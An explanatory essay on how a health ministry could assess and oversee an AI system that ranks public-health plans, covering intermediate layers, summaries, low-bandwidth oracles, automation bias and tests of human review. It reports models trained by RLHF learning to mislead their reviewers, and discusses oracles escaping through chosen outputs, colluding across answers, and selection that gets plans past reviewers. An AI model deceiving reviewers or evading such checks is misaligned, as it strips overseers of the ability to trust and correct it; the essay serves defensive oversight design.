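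The ministry therefore has to ask its supplier how the plan-writing model was trained, as well as how many plans it writes. If the supplier trained it in rounds of best-of-n, the ministry needs the number of rounds and the n in each. If the supplier used reinforcement learning, it can report the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, although a nat of divergence from reinforcement learning is not equivalent to a nat from best-of-n. The ministry also needs to know about training if it uses a quantiliser, because if the supplier has already trained the base model to score well, the bound of 1/q applies relative to that model's plans, and the ministry has no guarantee relative to the plans its own experts would write.

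## Step three: trace what happens between the search and the action

A ranked list does not affect a disease by itself. Before a nurse vaccinates anyone, a program has to summarise the winning plans, the committee has to choose one, and officials have to hire staff and spend money to carry it out. Anything between the search and the action is a *layer*. Some layers leave the danger unchanged, and a summary can even increase it, though people tend to think of every layer as a safeguard.

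### Proposing, promoting and acting

*Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (Sourbut, 2022), a series of posts on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, divides a decision into three steps. *Proposing* produces candidates, *promoting* raises some and lowers others by some criterion, and *acting* turns the result into activity in the world. A climbing plant takes all three steps. It sends out shoots in many directions, tests what they touch for support and light, and grows and coils where the test went well.

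Sourbut calls a decision with only one candidate a *reaction*. A thermostat reacts, because it switches the heating on without comparing this with any other action.

The action that ends one decision can start another. The plan ranker makes the first of three decisions:

| | Propose | Promote | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker | drafts a million plans | scores them | prints the best ten |
| Committee | takes the ten plans, or none | debates and votes | instructs officials |
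| Officials | think of ways to carry out the plan | pick what will work locally | hire, buy and vaccinate |

Sourbut thinks many discussions focus too much on promoting and too little on proposing. Gradient descent proposes a single change at each step, with no alternatives to compare it against, yet it works well because the proposal is good. Natural selection tests a huge number of random variations and needs far more resources to do about as well. The committee is weak because it promotes plans but hardly proposes any. If all ten plans save money by neglecting other diseases, the committee can only choose the plan that neglects them least or adopt none.

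### What each kind of layer does to the plan

The ministry can find out what a layer contributes by asking how much the outcome would change if the search had produced a different plan. The link between the search and the world is strong if changing the plan changes the outcome in the way the search predicted.

Some layers pass the plan on unchanged, like the person in Yudkowsky's example who retypes a DNA sequence into an email, or a clerk who copies a dosing schedule into the ordering system. In Sourbut's terms, the clerk is only reacting. The clerk could refuse but has no grounds to, and the link between the search and the action stays as strong as if the ranker had placed the order itself.

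Other layers compress the plan, and their effect depends on who receives the full version. Suppose the ranker writes a 300-page plan and a one-page summary. If the committee members read only the summary but officials follow the full plan, everything the search chose is still carried out, and the ranker is harder to control because the members know less than if they had read the whole plan. If officials receive only the summary and have to work out the rest themselves, most of the search's choices are never carried out, which weakens the link between the search and the action.

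A third kind of layer rejects plans. Suppose a team of reviewers misses 10% of harmful plans and passes 90% of good ones. If 1% of the plans that reach the team are harmful, only about one in 900 of the plans it passes is harmful. But strong selection for a faulty score might fill the top of the list with harmful plans. If 90% are harmful, then

harmful plans that pass = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

good plans that pass = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

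and half of the plans that pass are harmful, even though the reviewers are as good as before. A second team of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first team's, would cut the harmful share to one in ten. If the second team had the same blind spots as the first, the share would stay at half.

The reviewers are least useful when the search selects plans for getting past them. The share of harmful plans they miss then rises towards 100%, and eventually they reject only good plans. Review weakens the link between search and action only if the reviewers have grounds for rejection that the search has not optimised against. The ministry therefore has a reason to keep the reviewers' past verdicts out of the ranker's training data.

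The last kind of layer adds knowledge or choices of its own. Officials who know that northern villages empty during the harvest will move the vaccination days. Each such choice replaces one of the ranker's, so the ranker determines fewer of the details. But these choices can also make the plan more likely to achieve its goal, because capable officials fix its mistakes whether the goal is good or bad. Their knowledge protects the public only if they are allowed to use it to question the goal as well as the method.

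In his notes on the 2021 debate, Soares wrote that a loop in which people and an AI keep re-evaluating and replanning together is still a plan, and that if it works, it probably has the same tendency to stay on target that he found frightening in a written plan. He is right if people correct only the method. If they can also drop the goal, the loop will reach it less reliably, which by his own account makes the loop less frightening.

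### A summary that stands in front of the full plan

Armstrong examined the case in which people read a short version of a plan and carry out the long one. In *Tools versus agents*, he imagined asking a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. It might return a long list of ways to kill everyone, using plague, nuclear weapons or tiny robots, and the good solutions might not be on the list. He thought even this list would be valuable, because the tool's designers could see what it had misunderstood and correct it.

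Real plans would not come with such clear labels. An efficient plan would consist of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician or type a series of commands. Readers could not tell from these what the plan would lead to, so they would depend on the summary. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem".

Armstrong could not find a reliable way to get good summaries. Scoring them by readers' reactions rewards misleading ones. If designers write down an objective definition of a good summary, they may leave out something important, such as human autonomy, and the search will sacrifice it. People also can't compare several summaries and pick the best, because they don't know what the summaries describe. Designers could train the tool on toy problems with known answers, but this would not guarantee accuracy about plans that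 affect the whole future. He was left with spot checks, which he considered better than nothing but weak security.

One commenter objected to his assumption that nobody could read the AI's reasoning. Many AI systems at the time stored their knowledge in a readable form, and the commenter suggested that simpler AI systems could monitor more complex ones. Another commenter thought the assumption was justified, because almost all but the simplest methods were already hard to read.

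Armstrong's conclusion is too pessimistic for many health plans. A team of epidemiologists can read ten 300-page plans in a few weeks. The ministry can ask the team to write the summaries from the plans, without seeing the ranker's version or its scores. The team can then add what they know, and the ranker has no influence over what they leave out. This stops working when a plan contains something the epidemiologists can't follow, such as a large piece of software, and Armstrong's argument then applies in full.

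### A short plan that replaces the full one

In the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested training a planner whose whole output is a short, high-level description of a plan, so that only the broad details get through. He thought that part of a plan helps the people who carry it out and part may work against them. He hoped that one part could be much larger than the other, though he did not believe that the two differ in kind or that anyone could separate them.

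Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in how hard the planner has to work to find the plan. His example of a safe high-level planner was a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" If a short plan was more useful than this, he asked why people had not already thought of it. Finding it might have taken a powerful search through many complicated facts about the world, which he considered very dangerous if aimed even slightly wrong. Otherwise, he expected the plan to be too weak to save the world.

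A short output can come from a dangerous search, but a plan can be hard to find and still be safe to receive. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died in a Vienna maternity ward when doctors washed their hands in chlorinated lime. Doctors had missed this for a very long time, yet the instruction fits into a sentence, and any hospital could try it for a month and stop if it failed. A health ministry can be content with a much less powerful plan than the one Yudkowsky was asking for, which had to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. There may be no plan that powerful that is as easy to test as handwashing.

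In Ngo's split between 99% of effort on the task and 1% on manipulation, Yudkowsky called even the 1% lethal, but this applies to a system that can express the results of that thinking in its output. If manipulating the officials takes a page of careful argument, it will not fit into a twenty-word plan, but some manipulation needs only a name. "Put Dr Smith in charge" is five words long, and if the search chose Smith because Smith would let the ranker run the programme, the officials will give the ranker control by following the plan.

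Ngo later suggested that designers could estimate how much a system would learn about people by asking how much extra reward it gets in training from modelling them, compared with getting better at its task. If the system's output is too short for much manipulation, the extra reward may be small. Yudkowsky answered that humans learned to build nuclear reactors without being selected for it, because the abilities that helped their ancestors chip hand axes and outwit rivals also worked for physics. His answer means that a low reward for manipulation is only weak evidence that a planner can't manipulate.

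### Counting the bits

Instead of asking for short plans, the ministry can restrict the form of the output so tightly that it can calculate a limit on the ranker's influence. Suppose people write ten plans and the machine only puts them in order. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, so the ranking conveys at most

log2(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8 bits

A plan that the machine writes itself conveys far more information. If the machine has eight plausible choices for each word on average, each word carries 3 bits, and a thousand-word plan carries 3,000 bits.

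The number of bits matters because steering takes information. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control in machines and living things, expressed this in his law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, K the variety that passive buffering removes, and V(E) the variety left in the result. All four can be measured in bits. Suppose a house faces eight kinds of weather (3 bits) and has a heater with two settings (1 bit). If each kind of weather needs a different response, at least 2 bits of variety remain, so the house will have four or more different temperatures. If thick walls remove another bit, there could be as few as two.

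A similar limit applies to harm. Let N be the number of different outputs the machine can give, and T some outcome that the ministry fears. The machine can do no more for T than choose the output that makes T most likely. The chance of T under that output can't be larger than the chances under all N outputs added together, and that sum is N times their average. So

chance of T when the machine chooses ≤ N × chance of T when the output is random

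Suppose a random ordering of the ten plans would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading officials to hand the ministry over to the machine. The machine can't raise this chance above about one in 275,000 by choosing the order, however intelligent it is. For a thousand-word plan, N has 904 digits, so the bound doesn't limit the risk. Even a twenty-word plan carries about 60 bits, which makes N about a billion billion. Ngo's short plans are therefore too long for this guarantee, although they may be safer than long ones in practice.

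The calculation has to include everything that reaches a reader. If the ranker also prints a six-digit score beside each plan, the scores alone can carry 199 bits. The ministry can avoid this by printing only the order. It should also release the list at a fixed time, because a ranker that controls the delay can use it to send information.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke based their *low-bandwidth oracle* on this kind of restriction. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and has at least one possible output, e, that would eventually get it released. If it can output anything, it will output e. The designers therefore give it a list of permitted answers that does not contain e. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers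 can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter messages. However, nobody knows how short a harmful message to a particular reader could be.

The oracle must also be *episodic*, meaning it maximises only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but together form a dangerous message. Two oracles can do the same. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so each answer takes 10 bits, but the designers trust only messages of up to 5 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when someone reads it.

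The plan ranker would have trouble meeting this condition. If it orders ten plans every week, it can transmit more than 1,100 bits a year. The ministry would have to finalise the score for each list before asking for the next list, but it takes five years to count the deaths that a plan averts.

Plans are also harder to score than share picks. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's starting example, an oracle names the company whose shares will do best over the next week. Everyone can see how all the shares did, so the oracle can get 1 point for naming the best, 0 for the worst and something in between for the others. A ministry never sees how the plans it rejected would have done. For cases like this, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest carrying out both the oracle's choice and another option drawn at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. The ministry could try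 the two plans in similar districts for a year, which would also shorten the wait.

People read this oracle's answers, so its predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had not answered.

### A few bits can still pick the worst plan

The capacity argument limits how much more likely the machine can make an outcome, so it offers little protection against outcomes that were already fairly likely. Suppose one of the ten human-written plans contains a dosing error that would kill thousands of people. A random order would put this plan first one time in ten, but the machine can put it first every time, because picking one plan out of ten takes only 3.3 bits.

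Very few bits are enough for this because people have already written a complete, workable plan that happens to be disastrous, and the machine only has to select it. To persuade officials to give up control, the machine would have to supply the argument itself. A narrow channel therefore protects well against harm that the machine has to design in detail, but poorly against harmful plans already on the list.

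For this reason, a low-bandwidth ranker is only as safe as the worst plan it can rank first. Before the ministry uses one, the committee should be willing to carry out any of the ten plans. The ranking can then waste an opportunity, but it can't put a disastrous plan first unless the committee has overlooked the danger. This condition is demanding, and it means giving up plans that no human would think of. If the ministry tries to recover those plans by having a second AI system write the ten options, thousands of bits of machine-written text reach the officials again, even though the ranker still sends only 22.

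### Where the search is in a cat

So far, the search has been in the ranker and the layers have been outside it. Engineers might hope to make the same division inside an AI system, by finding the part that searches and treating the rest as harmless. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether this is possible, using a cat as their example.

Ngo thought the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, recognises patterns rather than searching for results that score well, and Yudkowsky largely agreed. Ngo then suggested that most of the cat's consequentialism lies between the visual cortex, where the cat recognises a mouse, and the motor cortex, which produces the signals for catching it.

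Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could locate consequentialism so neatly. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small parts throughout its brain may change. The next time it sees a mouse, these parts respond in learned patterns, without any obvious search. The responses still work together to catch the mouse because earlier successes and failures shaped them all. Inspecting the neurons one by one would not reveal the consequentialism. Sourbut describes more generally how a slow process of adjustment can do the deliberating in advance and leave behind reflexes that look deliberate.

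Yudkowsky also gave a criterion for ruling a part out. The visual cortex is not part of the loop that makes the cat good at catching mice, to the extent that failing to catch the mouse leaves the cortex unchanged. This criterion is more useful to engineers than looking for a search, because they usually know what feedback they used to train each part of a system.

Suppose the plan ranker has one network that scores plans and another that writes summaries. The summary network never compares plans, and it is probably harmless if engineers trained it only to match summaries written by independent experts. But if they adjusted both networks whenever the committee adopted a plan, the summary network has learned to help get plans adopted. Replacing the scoring network with a random number generator would not fix this, because the summary network would still make any plan it received sound attractive.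 Engineers can test for this by giving it poor plans written by people and checking whether its summaries mention the faults.

A part can meet the criterion without being dangerous. Evolution shaped both the cat's claws and its stomach for survival, but the claws catch prey and the stomach only digests it. Engineers therefore have a reason to test a part shaped by shared feedback, and some reason to trust one whose feedback is separate.

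The same question applies to the people in the outer layers. If the minister replaces committee members who reject too many of the ranker's plans, after a few years the committee will consist of people who approve them, even if no member is dishonest or careless. The committee will still review and vote on plans, but it will have fewer independent grounds for rejecting them.

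## Step four: test whether human reviewers catch bad plans

The usual defence of a ranker is that a person makes the decision. The committee can turn down all ten plans, so a bad plan should reach the public only if the committee misses its flaws. Researchers have measured how often people miss such flaws, usually by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

### What people do with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion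 was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong so often, so these results don't carry over directly to practice. But they suggest that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it.

Training in the use of AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared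 with 84.9% for those who got error-free advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy well below it. The same review notes that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, so a committee may be especially likely to defer when it reviews a 300-page plan.

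The results are similar outside medicine. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice equally often whether or not the AI had been designed to be fair. Interviews suggested that this was only partly due to inattention, as the professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A health committee might notice that a plan neglects other diseases and approve it anyway, because the minister wants results on the disease it targets.

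People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite this case in *What is Human in Judgment?*, which compares 236 US military cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public. Participants identified a military target, then received advice and could change their answer. The cadets' trust in the advice was better calibrated than the public's. Military training may be the reason, but the study could not establish this.

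The order of events in that experiment may also have helped. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention as they approve one request after another, and the loss of skill when a machine does most of a task.

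Short experiments may therefore make reviewers look better than they would after several years in the job. The experiments also give reviewers many errors to find, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. It gives the example of an agency where AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by 50%, since 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

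### Whether adding a person improves the result

A reviewer who accepts some bad advice may still make better decisions with the machine than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

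The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study, run with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, show the contrast:

| Correct answers | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
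|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is also how the committee works.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

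These averages don't settle whether the ministry should have a committee, because one that chose slightly worse plans than the ranker in most years could still be worth having if it stopped one disaster. But the explanation for the hotel reviews should worry the ministry, since members who are worse than the ranker at judging plans may also be bad at telling which of its plans to reject. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of the task, although this finding is exploratory. The ministry could, for example, ask members to look only for harms that the ranker does not score.

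### Models that learned to convince their reviewers

In the experiments on automation bias, researchers chose the errors. A ranker scored on approval may instead favour plans whose errors reviewers don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard method for training a model to produce answers people rate highly.

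The team trained two small language models, one to answer questions about a long passage and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. The first model's training score came from another model that predicted human judgements, either on this task or on chatbot conversations in general. The team had noticed that people mostly check code with a few simple tests, so it rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program.

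| Training score | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs had hardly become more correct. The reviewers were trying at least as hard, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

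The errors were different after training. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up arguing for the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. When the untrained model wrote a wrong program, it usually failed the first test a student wrote, but the trained model produced wrong programs that passed every test the students wrote. Its code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that students looked for first.

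Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often, so the main cause of the misleading answers was the flawed score rather than training in general. The rates for a ministry could be quite different, because the models had only about 7 billion parameters and the reviewers had minutes, while a committee has weeks. More time should help reviewers, but a more capable model could hide its errors better.

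### Judging work beyond one's own expertise

The readers and students in those experiments could have done the tasks themselves, given enough time, but committee members could not have found the top plans among a million and may not be able to follow every part of them. Carro, Mester and colleagues studied people judging technical claims outside their expertise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, heard from an AI model, and chose again.

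When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. When two copies of the model argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further, so a committee might do better to vote both before and after its discussion.

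Even the best of these methods left people wrong about a third of the time on questions with two possible answers. But debate has also helped in other studies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that it raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among people who started with mainstream scientific views.

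Like the single adviser, the ranker's summary argues for one plan. The ministry could have a second system argue against each plan. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw arguments for both possible answers did better when the AI's own guess was wrong, but there was no evidence that people working with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone.

Asking the ranker to explain its choices is less reliable. On questions from the US law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people corrected 27.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and 47.5% when they also saw an AI-written explanation, which still left more than half uncorrected. Explanations can even make AI reviewers worse. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage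 points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation.

Some reviewers can be useful without understanding the whole plan. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the fact that a narrow expert who can't pick the right answer can often rule out a wrong one. A pharmacist may not know whether a plan will halve deaths, but may know that its dose would be fatal to children.

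### When checking is easier than finding

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a hundred yes-or-no choices that together meet a long list of conditions may require searching an enormous number of combinations. But if an AI system supplies a combination that works, anyone can confirm it by checking each condition. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses this kind of problem to explain how a weaker party can supervise a stronger one. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is another example, since the checking programs didn't need to be good at finding proofs.

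Nothing comparable shows that a plan is safe. To be sure that a 300-page plan contains nothing harmful, a reviewer has to consider every page and how the pages interact, which can take as much work as writing a plan. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee an AI system that marked students' tests began by marking the tests themselves, and concluded that this was inefficient.

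It is often much easier to check a claim that a plan is harmful than a claim that it is safe. If a critic points to the dose on page 212, the pharmacist can check it in a minute. AI critics are therefore promising even when nobody fully trusts them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI checker flagged 29 proofs as wrong, and two experts confirmed 26 of the errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used AI to propose possible errors in solutions and then check each one. With this method, 46% fewer invalid solutions reached human experts than when AI judges voted, and no more valid solutions were wrongly rejected.

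People can also improve on an AI system's answers by critiquing them, even when they would do worse answering the questions themselves. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with mathematics questions from China's university entrance examination. A small AI model got 46% right. People solving the questions themselves did worse, but people who critiqued the model's answers got 53% right.

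A critic's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that a plan is good, because the critic may have the same blind spots as the ranker. Using several AI critics helps less than one might expect. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated criticisms of 82 published papers. The AI reviewers raised many issues that no human had raised, but their criticisms overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers' did. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

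### How selection can defeat a good reviewer

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on blind spots. The numbers are invented. Suppose 1% of the candidate plans are harmful, and harmful plans are twenty times as common in the top ten because the score overrates them. The average list then contains

10 × 0.01 × 20 = 2 harmful plans

If reviewers miss 5% of harmful plans, the number that gets through is

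2 × 0.05 = 0.1 per list

Now suppose the search has in effect selected for what reviewers miss, so that they miss half of the harmful plans on the list:

2 × 0.5 = 1 per list

The same reviewers, working just as hard, let through ten times as many harmful plans. Testing them on ordinary harmful plans would still give a miss rate of 5%.

It doesn't take an extreme preference to produce this change. Let m be the share of harmful candidates that reviewers would miss, and suppose each of these is r times as likely to reach the list as a harmful plan they would catch. The share they miss on the list is then

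m × r / (m × r + 1 − m)

With m = 0.05, this equals one half when r = 19. A million candidates would include 10,000 harmful plans, and reviewers would miss 500 of them, enough to fill the list fifty times.

Reviewers therefore have to be equally likely to miss a harmful plan whatever its score. If they are, r is 1 and the miss rate stays at 5% however strongly the ranker selects.

Keeping the committee's verdicts out of the training data helps, but it does not guarantee independence. In the programming experiment of Wen and colleagues, the model was not trained on the students' verdicts and never saw their tests. It still learned to get past the students, because they and the score both relied on simple tests. Likewise, a ranker whose forecasts ignore other diseases will favour plans that get past a committee that also ignores them. Reviewers who know about things the score leaves out, such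 as other diseases, budgets or the law, are therefore a better choice than more people who think like the modellers.

Using different AI models may also make the review more independent. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both additions together, so it doesn't show how much the traffic light contributed.

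### How to test a review stage

The ministry can begin by planting bad plans. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) offers a model in its study of an AI system that rates teaching videos. Twelve experts first rated the videos without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the scores, including 26 that the researchers had altered by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. When an altered score and a sound one were picked at random, there was a 77% chance that the experts agreed less with the altered one, compared with 50% for guessing. This is far from perfect, even though the researchers had kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video.

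A small test can be misleading. Reviewers who miss 5% of harmful plans have a 36% chance of catching all of 20 planted ones, since 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, but less than a 5% chance of catching all of 59. Reviewers therefore need to catch about 59 planted plans in a row before the ministry can be fairly confident that they miss fewer than 5%. The ministry should spread the planted plans thinly among real ones, because reviewers who see a bad plan every day will be more alert, and it must withdraw any planted plan that the committee approves.

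The kind of flaw matters at least as much as the number. Wen and colleagues tested a method that detects deception by reading a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect on models deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the errors produced by Wen and colleagues' own training. Planted plans written by a colleague may be just as unrepresentative. The ministry should include harmful plans that the ranker put near the top and that outside experts identified as harmful after a long investigation.

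When reviewers miss a bad plan, the ministry should find out why. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often people carry out a check incorrectly. If the committee's checklist never mentions drug interactions, the ministry has to change the checklist. If it does mention them but a tired member skipped the page, giving the committee fewer plans to review might help more.

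Planted plans measure how often reviewers miss harm, but a blind comparison can show whether they miss it more often in plans the system ranks highly. The ministry would mix top-ranked plans with plans drawn at random from the million, put them all in the same format and remove the scores. Reviewers would judge them without knowing which were which, as about 30 referees did with AI-written proofs under double-blind rules in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). Outside experts with far more time would then decide which plans were harmful. If reviewers missed 5% of the harmful plans in the random group and 50% in the top-ranked group, their errors would clearly not be independent of the score.

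This comparison takes a lot of expert time. With the illustrative numbers, the experts would have to study about 6,000 random plans to find 60 harmful ones, but only about 300 top-ranked plans. AI critics could pick out suspicious plans for the experts to study first. But the harmful plans found in the random group would then mostly have flaws that critics can detect, and reviewers may also find those flaws easier to notice. The ministry should therefore have the critics pick from both groups in the same way.

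Finally, the ministry should track what happens after approval, although this is too slow to replace the other tests. Suppose each list holds eight good plans and two harmful ones, reviewers pass all the good ones, and the committee picks at random from the plans that remain. If reviewers miss 5% of harmful plans, the committee will adopt a harmful one about once in 90 lists. If they miss half, it will adopt one about once in nine or ten lists. With one list a year, the ministry could wait a decade to discover that its reviewers were missing half of the harmful plans.

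The ministry can learn sooner by asking each reviewer to write down, before seeing any score, what a plan will cost, how many deaths it will avert in its first year and what side effects to expect. Officials can compare these forecasts with the results every year. If reviewers are too optimistic about plans from the top of the list, but about right on programmes the ministry chose in other ways, the ranker is probably favouring plans with some feature that reviewers overrate.

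## Step five: check whether the ranking changes what it later ranks

A committee that reads the plan ranker's lists every year may gradually change its mind about what makes a good plan. The plans it adopts also change the country. Building fifty clinics, for example, makes next year's clinic-based plans cheaper. Next year's ranking starts from opinions and facts that this year's ranking helped to produce.

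Recommender systems, which order posts, videos or products for their users, go through this cycle daily, so most of the research is about them. Suppose a recommender can show a reader one of two lists for two days. List A gets 6 clicks today and 6 tomorrow. List B gets 5 today, but it makes the reader more interested in its subject, so it gets 9 tomorrow.

A ranker scored on today's clicks picks A. Suppose engineers test two versions of the ranker, one that shows A and one that shows B, and keep whichever gets more clicks over the two days. A gets 12 and B gets 14, so they keep the version that shows B. Neither version predicts tomorrow's clicks, but the engineers kept the one whose list changes the reader's taste. If they keep selecting rankers this way, the system of ranker, readers and engineers steers people's tastes by feedback. That makes the system a control process, although the ranker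 inside it still only orders items.

A ranker is selected for changing its readers only if its list changes them, the change affects a later score, and training or the engineers act on that score. If any of these steps is missing, the ranker may still change people, but nothing selects it for doing so.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses such loops mathematically for predictions. It calls a prediction *performative* if making it affects the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

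Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the data that appear once people act on its predictions. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average error of model θ on D(θ)

Engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a new model to the data that appeared while the last one was in use, deploy it and repeat. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining would not change it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. The stable and optimal models are often different.

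Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to clinics. Suppose the ministry publishes a forecast of each clinic's chance of staying open for another year. Half the clinics are strong and half are weak. If the ministry gave every clinic a forecast of 50%, then 70% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones would stay open. But staff read the forecasts and prefer to work at clinics with a future, so each point above 50% adds a quarter of a point to a clinic's real chance, and each point below takes away a quarter. For a strong clinic,

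real chance = 70% + 0.25 × (forecast − 50%)

A model trained on old data forecasts 70% for strong clinics, which raises their real chance to 75%. The retrained model forecasts 75%, which raises it to 76.25%. After a few more rounds, the model is stable, with the forecast and the real chance both at about 76.7%.

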